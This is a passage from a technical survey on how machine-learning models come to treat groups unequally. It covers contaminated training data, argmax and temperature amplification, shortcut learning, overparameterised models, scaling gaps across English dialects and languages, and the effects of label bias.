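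Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove a related result about groups. They consider an adversary who can overwrite a randomly selected fraction of the training records, and show that in some problems this adversary can force any learning method to produce an unfair classifier, regardless of the amount of data. They measure unfairness as the gap between groups' acceptance rates, either among all members or only among those who deserve acceptance. In the first case, the unavoidable gap is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the population, so it is roughly ten times as large for a group that makes up 5% as for one that makes up 50%. The adversary can also ensure that the unfair classifier is as accurate as possible, and a test of overall accuracy would then not reveal the problem.

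Their theorem does not rely on high dimension. Contamination that is rare in the whole dataset can be common within a small group, which can change what a model learns about that group even with few features. A small group can be at risk from both this concentration of contamination and high dimension.

Filtering can also harm small groups. *Being Robust* included a test on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when plotted in the two directions of greatest variation. Adding fake records destroyed the map. Diakonikolas and colleagues recovered it with their filter, but the filter also deleted some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four of the records were Turkish, and the researchers consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. The people who prepared the original dataset had already removed immigrants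 by hand as genetic outliers. Such deletions may be acceptable for a map, but a lender that cleaned its data this way could remove the applicants for whom it already has the least data.

### How far the result applies to real models

The ε√d result describes the worst case, in which every bad record is as long as it can be without standing out and all of them point in the same direction. Ordinary data errors are rarely so well aligned. The 55% example shows that partial alignment still matters, but how aligned the errors are in a real dataset has to be measured.

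Real features are also not independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so its 150,528 numbers do not amount to 150,528 separate directions in which contamination can accumulate. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) explain in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* that the error of the best estimates depends on the effective rank rather than the number of features. The effective rank is the total variance of all features divided by the variance in the single most variable direction. If 10,000 features each have a variance of 1, but one direction has a variance of 500, the effective rank is only 20. By the same reasoning, the effective rank limits how far contamination can move a plain average, relative to the spread of the data in the most variable direction.

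Filtering works poorly on such data because high variance in some direction no longer implies contamination. Anderson and Phillips took the numerical representations that four language models produced for the word "field" in sentences about farmland, and contaminated them with representations of "field" as an area of study. The basic filter failed badly on all four models. Even without contamination, it did worse than the plain average. A variant that scores records in many directions at once, and stops after deleting a set share of the data, came close to the average of the clean records. Oliveira and colleagues note a theoretical difficulty as well. When the covariance of the clean data is unknown, filtering methods have an extra error of order √ε, and there is evidence that no fast method can avoid it.

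A trained model is also more complicated than an average, but training relies on averages. At each step, every record has a gradient, which describes how changing the weights would change the error on that record. The training program adjusts the weights using the average of these gradients, which has as many dimensions as the model has parameters. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) reason that bad records affect a model when their gradients are large and point in the same direction, so they apply spectral filtering to the gradients. On a spam dataset with 1% planted records, their method had an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other ways of removing outliers and 3% without contamination. *GradSentry* (2026) applies a related idea to fine-tuning language models, but looks for unusual structure within each record's gradient instead of a direction that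 many records share.

These methods show that the same geometry is useful for trained models, but they do not extend the ε√d result to neural networks. For models in general, *Sever* guarantees only that training ends near a point where small changes to the weights would no longer reduce the average error on clean data. A neural network can have many such points, which may differ in how they treat different groups. The gradients also change as the network learns, so bad records may add up in a different direction at the end of training than at the start.

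## How training turns weak signals into one-sided predictions

A small distortion in the data can also grow later, during training and when the model chooses a single answer. Training tends to give weakly informative features too much weight when examples are scarce. And if the model gives an outcome a probability slightly above one half, it will usually predict that outcome every time.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

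Suppose a lender's features carry no information about who will repay, and 49% of its 10,000 past borrowers repaid. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes is to predict default for everyone. If clerks wrongly record 200 of the defaults as repayments, 2% of the records are contaminated (ε = 0.02) and the recorded repayment rate rises to 51%. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on these records is to predict repayment for everyone.

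If 51% of group A and 49% of group B repaid their loans, and a model can tell the groups apart but has no other useful information, it will predict repayment for everyone in A and nobody in B. This turns a gap of 2 percentage points in actual repayment into a gap of 100 points in predicted repayment.

Real features usually carry some information, which softens the effect. Leino and colleagues give an exact formula for a simple case with two classes, in which the features are independent within each class and follow bell curves that differ only in their means. Let p be the share of people in class 1, and D the distance between the class means in standard deviations. For the most accurate classifier possible, B (the share of people it puts in class 1 minus the share who belong there) is

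B = 1 − p − (1 − p)·Φ(β + D/2) − p·Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first Φ term is the share of class 0 that the classifier correctly puts in class 0, and the second is the share of class 1 that it wrongly puts there.

Take p = 0.75 and D = 0.5. Then β = −1.099 / 0.5 = −2.197. The classifier puts Φ(−1.947) = 2.6% of class 0 and Φ(−2.447) = 0.7% of class 1 into class 0. Weighted by the size of each class, that is about 1.2% of everyone, so the classifier predicts class 1 for the other 98.8%. More informative features shrink the excess quickly:

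| Distance between class means (D) | Share predicted to be in class 1 | Excess over the true 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 23.8 points |
| 1 | 89.0% | 14.0 points |
| 2 | 78.6% | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 75.9% | 0.9 points |

The formula is also roughly accurate on real data. In a diabetes dataset where the larger class made up 66% of records and D was 1.15, Leino and colleagues' classifier over-predicted that class by 8 percentage points, and the formula gives about 9.

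Removing this excess lowers accuracy. With D = 0.5, the best classifier is right 75.1% of the time, barely better than the 75% it would get by always predicting class 1. If the lender moves the cutoff so that the model predicts class 1 for exactly 75% of people, accuracy drops to about 69%, but the share of class 0 that the model classifies correctly rises from 2.6% to about 38%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who bears it.

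Applying the formula to each group separately shows how a gap between them changes. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, the model can tell the groups apart, and its other features separate repayers from defaulters by half a standard deviation. The most accurate rule approves about 80% of A and 20% of B, so a 20-point gap in repayment becomes a 60-point gap in approval. If the features separated repayers from defaulters by two standard deviations, the approval gap would be only 23 points.

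In all these cases the model's probabilities can be perfectly accurate. The amplification comes from turning 51% into "yes" and 49% into "no". A lender that used the probabilities to set interest rates would offer borrowers at 51% and 49% almost the same rate.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020), Jia, Meng and colleagues measured how much of the amplification in a real model comes from having to pick one answer. On the imSitu photographs, average amplification was 9.7 points in the model's top predictions but only 3.2 points in its probabilities. Correcting the probabilities brought their amplification close to zero and barely changed accuracy, but the top predictions still had 6.7 points. Most of the amplification therefore came from having to pick one answer. It is less clear why the probabilities were skewed, but Jia and colleagues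 suspect overfitting, because the probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted.

### Temperature and generated text

A language model faces the same choice at every word. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called temperature, T, determines how strongly the program favours the likeliest ones. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

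q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% in a sentence about an engineer. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from these probabilities unchanged, and 60% of the sentences contain "he". At 0.5, the share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. At 0.25 it is 84%, and if the program always picks the more likely word it is 100%. A temperature of 2 reduces the share to 55%.

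In real models, the effect of decoding settings on bias depends on training. According to *How far can bias go?* (2024), these settings made little difference to gender bias in the base version of OLMo, an open language model, but did affect it in the instruction-tuned versions.

Post-training can also make the probabilities themselves one-sided, and sampling from them unchanged then produces one-sided answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution. For some of their tasks, recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows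 a maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues also compared three smaller models before and after instruction tuning. On average, 19% to 20% of the base models' answers would have had to change to match the requested distribution, compared with 34% to 54% for the tuned versions. In OLMo 2, the mismatch grew at every stage of post-training, from 24% to 44%. Further pretraining on ordinary text and code did not have this effect.

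One reason is the way that training on human ratings works. A common method rewards answers that raters prefer while penalising departures from the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution to this problem:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / c)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the answer with a 60% probability earns a reward 0.1 higher than the alternative, and c = 0.05. The odds in its favour rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11, a probability of about 92%. Small differences in reward therefore have a large effect when the penalty is weak. *Verbalized Sampling* finds that such differences are common because raters systematically favour familiar text. The higher reward then tends to go to the answer that was already most likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning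 is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that, under common settings, the training target itself concentrates on few answers, so more careful optimisation would not fix the problem.

Not all models narrow their output this way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs were more varied than the data they were meant to imitate. The 60/40 example shows how temperature changes a given set of probabilities, but it isn't enough to predict how skewed a particular model's output will be.

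### Why weak features get too much weight

Choosing the most likely answer does not create bias when the classes are balanced and the model is the best possible, since Leino and colleagues' formula gives B = 0 for p = 0.5. But a model trained on limited data is not the best possible.

Suppose half of a lender's past borrowers repaid. Two features each average 1 among those who repaid and 0 among those who defaulted, but one has a variance of 1 and the other 10. The noisier feature is a weak predictor because its values overlap heavily between the two groups. If the features are independent, the ideal weight for each is the difference in averages divided by the variance, which gives 1 for the strong feature and 0.1 for the weak one.

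The usual training loop, called gradient descent, reaches those weights only gradually:

1. All the weights start at zero, so the model gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. The first adjustment to each weight is proportional to the difference in averages between the classes. It takes no account of variance, so both features gain about the same weight.
2. The weak feature's noise now pushes some borrowers' scores in the wrong direction. Later adjustments lower its weight, but only in response to errors on the training examples.
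3. With many examples, these errors keep pushing the weight down towards 0.1. With few examples and many features, the model can soon fit every example. The errors nearly disappear, the adjustments shrink with them, and the weight stays too high.

Leino and colleagues showed the result experimentally but did not prove it. They compared trained weights with the ideal ones and found that training overestimated the weights of the weak features. The overestimate grew with the features' variance and shrank as the training set grew.

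One overweighted feature does little harm, but the effects of many that point the same way add up. In Leino and colleagues' synthetic data, each class has one strong feature in its favour, and all the weak features have higher averages in class 1. For a member of class 1, the weak features each add a little to the score, and together they add a lot. For a member of class 0, they add nothing on average, so their total is noise and is positive about half the time. The model could compensate by lowering the constant that it adds to every score, but training adjusts this constant like a single weight, which is too slow to offset hundreds of others.

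With 1,000 weak features and balanced classes, the model over-predicted class 1 by 24.1 points and was right 74.9% of the time. These figures imply that it misclassified about 49% of class 0 and 1% of class 1.

In other tests, Leino and colleagues trained models on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. With the variance fixed at 10, bias increased with the number of weak features and decreased with the number of examples. With 256 weak features, bias appeared only when the features were noisy enough, and they had to be noisier when the training set was larger. As the noise became extreme, the models eventually stopped using those features. Models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time, showed the bias consistently, while some other training methods produced much less of it on the same data.

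These experiments concern classes, not groups of people. The bias would become a group bias if the weak features that point towards default were also proxies for group membership, such as postcodes or shops that are more common in one community. Members of that community would then receive most of the excess predictions of default. This is plausible, but Leino and colleagues did not test it.

### Removing the weak features

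If weak features cause the bias, removing them should reduce it without making the model less accurate. Leino and colleagues rank features by their influence on the model's output, keep those with the most influence in each direction, and set the other weights to zero. They choose how many to keep by searching for the lowest bias that doesn't reduce accuracy on the training data.

They tested this on a neural network that predicts whether people had labelled a face "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classes were almost balanced, at 50.4% to 49.6%, but the network over-predicted the larger one by 7.7 percentage points. Removing features cut this to 0.2 points, a reduction reported as 95% in the paper's introduction and about 98% later on. Some reduction was expected, since the search selects for low bias. The slight rise in accuracy, from 79.6% to 79.9%, is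 more informative because it means the bias was not necessary for the model's accuracy.

The CelebA result supports the remedy more strongly than the explanation. Only 50.2% of the network's features pointed towards the larger class, so the numbers pointing each way were almost equal. A simpler method that removes features until those numbers are equal had no effect. Leino and colleagues call the success on neural networks somewhat surprising. On the synthetic data built to illustrate the problem, the method that worked on CelebA reduced the bias only from 24.1 to 23.6 points. A standard penalty on large weights reduced it to 5.7 points but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

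### What more data can fix

As the training set grows, a model of this kind approaches the most accurate classifier possible. When the classes are balanced, that classifier has no bias, so more data removes the excess caused by weak features. When 75% of people belong to one class and the features are poor, the most accurate classifier still puts 98.8% of people in that class, and more data would not change this. To reduce that share, the lender would need more informative features or have to accept lower accuracy.

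In experiments with image classifiers, more training data reduced amplification, but only beyond a certain size. Hall and colleagues added an artificial link between group and class to CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, and trained networks on different fractions of it. Networks trained on very small fractions also showed less amplification. Hall and colleagues suggest that these networks memorise accidental patterns and don't learn the link, so they cannot amplify it.

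### Learning a shortcut first

More data may not help in time if a spurious feature is much easier to learn than the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input has d features with values of +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two features differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither feature predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn them in combination. A third feature, the shortcut, equals the label in most examples and its opposite in the rest. The other features are noise.

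In the proof, the weights on the shortcut soon start to grow exponentially, and the network's predictions come to depend almost entirely on the shortcut. The weights on the XOR rule also grow during this period, but from values about √d times smaller. For the rest of training, the network classifies the majority correctly by a wide margin. These examples then contribute little to further updates, so the XOR weights nearly stop growing. After roughly as much training as the network would need to learn the XOR rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d increases.

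The theorem has restrictive assumptions:

- The network has two layers and uses a simple activation function called ReLU.
- Training uses large batches of new examples at every step, so the problem is not a shortage of data.
- The inputs are binary, with one correct rule and one shortcut.
- The minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows.

The last assumption is the most important for fairness, because real minorities do not vanish when someone adds more features. LaBonte and Muthukumar need it only for the later part of the proof, in which the shortcut remains dominant. The result that the network learns the shortcut first also holds when the minority's share is constant. In their simulations with larger minorities, the network eventually learned the XOR rule and classified both groups correctly, though it kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.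 They also analyse a simplified version with a single neuron, in which the weight on the correct rule grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ) / λ)

where λ is the minority's share. The rate is about 0.40 for a minority of 10% and 0.09 for a minority of 1%, so the smaller minority has to wait more than four times as long.

Other studies have found the same order of learning in more realistic networks. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. The network learned to use the background much faster than the bird. They also prove, for an approximation that treats the network as nearly linear, that the shortcut dominates early training if

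s(2α − 1) > c

Here s and c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the majority's share of the data. The spurious feature needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the core feature when the majority is 95% of the data, but five times as strong when the majority is 60%.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) supports the explanation that a network stops learning from examples once it classifies them correctly. In ordinary classifiers, the updates from majority examples quickly fell to almost nothing. This did not happen in generative classifiers, which learn what the images in each class look like and so can always learn more from an example. The preference for shortcuts therefore depends partly on what developers train a model to do.

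Hall and colleagues showed that the order of learning affects bias. They inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other, making inversion an artificial group that was easier to recognise than the class. Amplification was strongest early in training and declined as the network learned to recognise the classes. When they made the class easier to recognise than the group, the network initially reduced the bias. Subramonian and colleagues found that stopping training early, a common remedy, can reduce the amplification of error gaps in linear models, but Hall's results suggest that in a network with an easy shortcut it could leave the model near its most biased point.

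## When larger models widen the gap between groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that as they enlarged their models, the average error fell but the worst-group error rose. One might have expected larger models to treat small groups better, because a larger network has room for both a shortcut and the core feature, and can still learn the core feature after it has learned the shortcut.

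### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, varying the width (the number of channels in a network's layers) from 1 to 96. Few of the blond people in the training photographs are men, so gender is a spurious feature and blond men are the smallest group. For Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious feature, they trained a simple classifier using between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of a pretrained network's outputs as inputs. They also simulated 3,000 training examples, 90% of them from groups in which the spurious features agreed with the label.

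| Worst-group error on new examples | Best small model | Large models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large CelebA networks classified every training photograph of a blond man correctly. They had memorised these photographs, fitting each one through details that don't recur in other pictures. The spurious features were responsible for this, at least in the simulation. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced them with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

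The proposed explanation is that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising. Each simulated example has 100 core features and 100 spurious ones, and the core features have 100 times the variance of the spurious ones. Even averaged together, the core features point to the wrong label for about 16% of the 3,000 examples, or about 480. The spurious features point to the wrong label only for the 300 minority examples. An overparameterised model can fit every example either way, but it has to memorise about 480 exceptions if it relies on the core features and only 300 if it relies on the spurious ones. Each memorised example requires extra weight, and training a linear model ends at the solution with the smallest weights overall, which here relies on the spurious features.

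A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so relying on the spurious features would leave it with many training errors in the minority.

If the groups were the same size, the spurious features would be wrong for 1,500 examples, and the core features would require far less memorising. In the simulation, balancing the groups did reverse the effect, and large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model.

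High dimension makes memorising easy. When examples have many noisy features, the noise in one example is nearly at right angles to the noise in any other. A model can therefore correct its answer for one example without changing the rest. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with enough noise features, a linear model can get at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while the same model without noise features gets less than a quarter wrong. However, the proof assumes that the minority makes up no more than one example in 2,001 and that the spurious feature has almost no noise.

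### Why upweighting stops working

Sagawa and colleagues trained all of these models with the minority groups upweighted, so that every group counted equally. Without upweighting, the worst-group error was high at every size. Larger models trained with upweighting therefore did no worse than they would have without it, but they lost the benefit it gave small models.

Upweighting increases the penalty for errors on minority examples during training. Once a model can fit every example, it has no training errors left to penalise. In the linear case, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without upweighting.

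*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) tested ordinary training, without upweighting, in a range of settings. In every setting, larger models did at least as well on the worst group as smaller ones, and larger pretrained models often did better.

Deleting majority examples worked where upweighting failed, because it leaves fewer exceptions for a model using the core features to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on everything. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. This remedy requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

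Balancing the classes requires only class labels. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained image and text models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Larger models were more accurate on the worst group when the researchers balanced the classes with a suitable method. When they used an unsuitable method or did not balance the classes, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or reduced it.

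The suitable method depends on whether the small group belongs to the smaller or the larger class. Blond men belong to the smaller class in CelebA, so deleting people without blond hair keeps all the blond men and raises their share. In Waterbirds, land birds pictured on water belong to the larger class. Cutting that class to the size of the other deletes about 70% of these birds, and worst-group accuracy falls.

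LaBonte and colleagues also tried showing the model examples from the smaller class more often. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training, probably because the model overfitted the few examples it saw repeatedly. The best method for Waterbirds and CivilComments was a compromise that deleted part of the larger class and then sampled both classes equally.

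### Small networks can amplify bias too

Worst-group error doesn't show whether a model exaggerates an association. Hall and colleagues measured this amplification with the directional A→T score in experiments with inverted images, varying the number of layers from 8 to 110 and the width from 4 to 64 channels. Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and rose on either side, and it could be higher in very small networks than in very large ones.

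They suspect that amplification has different causes in small and large networks. A small network can extract only easy features, so it relies on inversion. A large network can recognise both the inversion and the object, and it uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so a developer who chose the most accurate network could end up with one larger than the size with the least amplification. The most accurate setting for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not minimise amplification either. The penalty that did was nearly three times as strong.

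Bias amplification generally grew as the link between inversion and class became stronger, until the link was almost perfect and there was little left to amplify. When Hall and colleagues overlaid two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, the networks again amplified the bias only if the group was clearly easier to recognise than the class. More data and longer training usually reduced amplification, although it rose again slightly at the end of training.

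Hall and colleagues found no amplification when inversion and class were unrelated, but the directional score cannot detect a new gap in balanced data.

### How a shared model can widen a gap in balanced data

Bell and Sagun looked for such gaps by comparing a shared model with separate models for each group. They built two groups of equal size from CIFAR-100, with no link between group and label. The task was to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group. A network trained on both groups had a larger accuracy gap between them than separate networks did.

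Across 30 such pairings, ResNet-18, a modern network, multiplied the gap by 1.19 (reported uncertainty 0.12). LeNet, an older and simpler network, multiplied the gap by 0.84 but was inaccurate on both groups. Widening ResNet-18 reduced its factor to almost 1, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models help when groups are balanced.

Bell and Sagun found the same effect in photographs of people when they trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces. The training data had equal numbers of faces and the same mix of ages for each annotated race. The network did worst on faces annotated as Black, and the gap between them and every other group but one was larger than expected from training on each group separately. For faces annotated as white, the gaps were smaller than expected.

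Subramonian and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how this can happen. They study two groups with d features and n training examples in total. To vary the size of the model independently of the data, they combine the features at random into m new ones and fit one weight to each. Two ratios then describe the problem:

- features to samples: φ = d/n
- parameters to samples: ψ = m/n

The model is overparameterised when ψ is above 1. Training minimises

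average squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This method is called ridge regression.

The groups may differ in how much their features vary. Suppose that the learned weights, translated back to the original features, miss the true ones by a distance e, and that a group's features are independent with variance a. The group's expected squared error is then

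a × e²

The same mistake in the weights therefore causes twice as much error for a group with a variance of 2 as for a group with a variance of 1. This happens even without a shortcut or a difference in group size. If the true weights also differ between the groups, no single set of weights can be right for both. LaBonte and colleagues found a related difference in fine-tuned networks. Even with balanced classes, the features of minority groups usually varied more in their most variable direction than those of the majority in the same class.

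A model with just enough parameters to fit every training example can have very large errors in its weights, because it needs extreme weights to reproduce the noise in the labels. With 10,000 examples split equally between two groups, a shared model reaches this point at 10,000 parameters, while separate models for each group reach it at 5,000. If there are more features than examples, the shared model seems to reduce bias at 5,000 parameters, where the separate models are at their worst, and to amplify it at 10,000, where the shared model is at its worst. Some of the measured amplification therefore depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of examples, and a still larger model may amplify bias less.

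When there were more features than examples, very large shared models still amplified the gap between groups, most of all when the numbers of features and examples were close. When there were clearly fewer features than examples, the gap in the shared model shrank as the model grew, then levelled off above zero.

Regularisation, such as the penalty λ, can reduce amplification of the gap by keeping the model from fitting noise. With 0.75 features per example, overparameterised models amplified the gap more as the penalty weakened. Stopping a linear model's training early has roughly the same effect as a stronger penalty. A very strong penalty removes the amplification, but only because the model learns very little about either group.

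In Bell and Sagun's networks, amplification peaked early in training at about 1.2 and then declined to slightly above 1, so early stopping could have made it worse. Weight decay had almost no effect. These results probably differ from those for linear models because linear models amplify bias late in training, by fitting noise, while the networks amplify it early, before they have learned the harder group. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics covers a simplified kind of network, and that bias may arise differently in nonlinear ones.

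Bell and Sagun reduced the disadvantaged group's accuracy gaps by adding photographs annotated as Black until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others. Showing the existing photographs twice as often helped less. A group that is harder for a model to learn may therefore need more training examples than the other groups.

### The extra training that small groups need

Ordinary training can take a long time to fit a group that is both small and hard to learn. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse this by splitting the total error L into the majority's contribution L₁ and the minority's contribution L₀. They call a model that training on L₁ alone would produce "stereotypical", and a model that training on L would produce "representative".

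They prove that the two lie close together when the minority contributes little to the total error. In their simplest example, the model has one parameter x, with

L₁ = x²/2 and L₀ = δ(x − c)²/2

The best value is 0 for the majority and c for the minority. The best single value for both groups together is δc/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.01, this is about 1% of the way from 0 to c.

Bachoc and colleagues also show that, for nearly all parameter values, a small step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error. The exceptions lie in small regions around the stereotypical models. A model can therefore complete most of its training while learning little about the minority.

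Their third result is a lower bound on the time needed to get from a stereotypical model to the representative one:

time ≥ (1/Λ) × ln(1/r)

Here Λ is the greatest curvature of the total error and r is the fraction of the distance that remains. In the one-parameter example, with a typical step size of 0.01, covering 99% of the distance takes about 450 steps. Even when the distance is short, progress is slow because the gradient is so small. In a test with ResNet-18 and a minority of about 3%, the two models' parameters differed by only 0.6%, yet moving from one to the other took 469 passes through the data.

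The delay was also large on census records. Bachoc and colleagues trained a network to predict income. High-income women were the minority group, at 3% of the training set. After overall accuracy reached 90%, accuracy for these women took a further 416% of that training time to reach 90%. If overall accuracy took 10 passes through the data, accuracy for these women would take about 52. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy could stop training at 90% while the model still misclassified all of these women.

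Larger networks caught up sooner. When the researchers kept only 50 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class, the delay was 450% for a network with 543,000 parameters and 145% for one with 42 million, though the networks also differed in design. Bachoc and colleagues therefore recommend larger networks and longer training.

That advice needs to be tested on new examples, because Bachoc and colleagues mostly measure the delay by accuracy on the training data, which cannot distinguish learning about a minority from memorising its examples. By this measure, Sagawa and colleagues' largest CelebA networks had caught up completely, yet they misclassified more than 60% of blond men in new photographs. Bachoc and colleagues also warn that overparameterised models may rely on spurious correlations.

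### Does the argument apply to language models?

The memorisation argument applies poorly to the pretraining of language models, because the training text is usually far too large for a model to fit exactly. Under a widely used rule from 2022, as the course provider Codefinity summarises it, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or about 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. Many developers use more tokens per parameter than this, which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) call over-training in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*.

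Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, but even then a model may not fit every training example. LaBonte and colleagues' text models never fitted all of MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, and the larger models were much more accurate on its worst group. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell slightly once the models were large enough to fit every example.

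A gap can also widen without any memorising, if larger models improve faster for one group than for another. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested this by training 255 language models with different amounts of computation, F. They describe the ratio between two groups' errors as

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

where γ reflects the initial difference and Δβ the difference in how fast the errors fall. If Δβ is positive, the disadvantaged group improves more slowly and the relative gap widens.

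The models improved on every regional variety of written English, but not equally. Each tenfold increase in computation narrowed the gap between US and Canadian English by 0.3% to 0.5%, left the gap for Singapore about the same, and widened it by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lanka and 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigeria. The models improved faster on varieties with more English speakers online, with a correlation of at least 0.82 across ten varieties. Gaps between academic subjects mostly closed.

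These changes are small, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. But Held and colleagues controlled the experiment by using the same design and training data at every size. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that increasing model size while holding the amount of data constant widened the gap for some varieties.

Differences between languages can grow much more. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, Google's Gemma 3 models rose in Arabic from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1% at 27 billion. In Amharic, the largest model reached only 41.3%, and most models of any size stayed near chance. *Ticket-Bench* (2025), which tests models as ticket-buying agents, found that as models grew, accuracy became more even across languages in two model families and less even in three.

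The pattern Held and colleagues found doesn't always hold for regional English either. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took general-knowledge questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other varieties. Gemma 2B then got 21.5% of the Singaporean English versions wrong and the larger Mistral 7B got 10.0% wrong, but these models come from different developers, so size may not be the cause. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that larger models recognised dialects better overall, but even the largest tended to mistake less common dialects, especially Canadian English, for better-represented ones.

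The evidence on stereotypes is just as mixed. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from the same families on decisions about people. When the prompt named someone as a dialect speaker, the larger model was more biased in 17 of the 18 comparisons with a significant difference. When the prompt contained dialect text instead, the larger model was more biased in all 22. By contrast, *Melange* (2026), a test using images, found that larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family were consistently fairer.

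The form of the question may explain some of the disagreement. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), bias rose significantly with model size in 9 of 15 tests that had models compare groups directly, but in only 1 of 15 tests that presented each group separately. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) found no simple relationship between size and bias on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. Accuracy did rise with size in one model family, though, from 49% to 89%.

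Paxton and colleagues also show that a low bias score can mislead. They compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, and 26 of the 50 compressed versions gave fewer biased answers than the originals, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. High scores on the test don't rule out stereotypes elsewhere. According to *StereoTales* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, but every model it tested, large or small, produced harmful stereotypes in open-ended writing.

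## Which flaws in the data lead to discriminatory decisions

Wrong labels can do more harm to a disadvantaged group than missing records. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two by damaging seven datasets. Removing a group from the training data often made little difference to how a model treated that group. Mislabelling part of the group often widened the gap in treatment between groups, especially when other features revealed who belonged to it.

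### Damaging datasets on purpose

Five of the datasets are tables covering income, employment, credit risk, reoffending and violent crime in US communities. The other two contain chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. Ceccon and colleagues trained deep neural networks on the images and three standard types of model, including logistic regression, on the tables. They trained each model ten times.

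They introduced under-representation by deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training records. To introduce label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative, for instance by recording high-earning women as low earners. They left the labels in the test data unchanged. They measured the strength of proxies by using a separate model to identify the group from the other features. A score of 0.5 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated the groups perfectly.

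Of their three fairness measures, the main one is the equal-opportunity gap:

gap = share of deserving people accepted in the advantaged group − the same share in the disadvantaged group

The other two measures, which compare overall acceptance rates and accuracy, gave broadly similar results. The table shows the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

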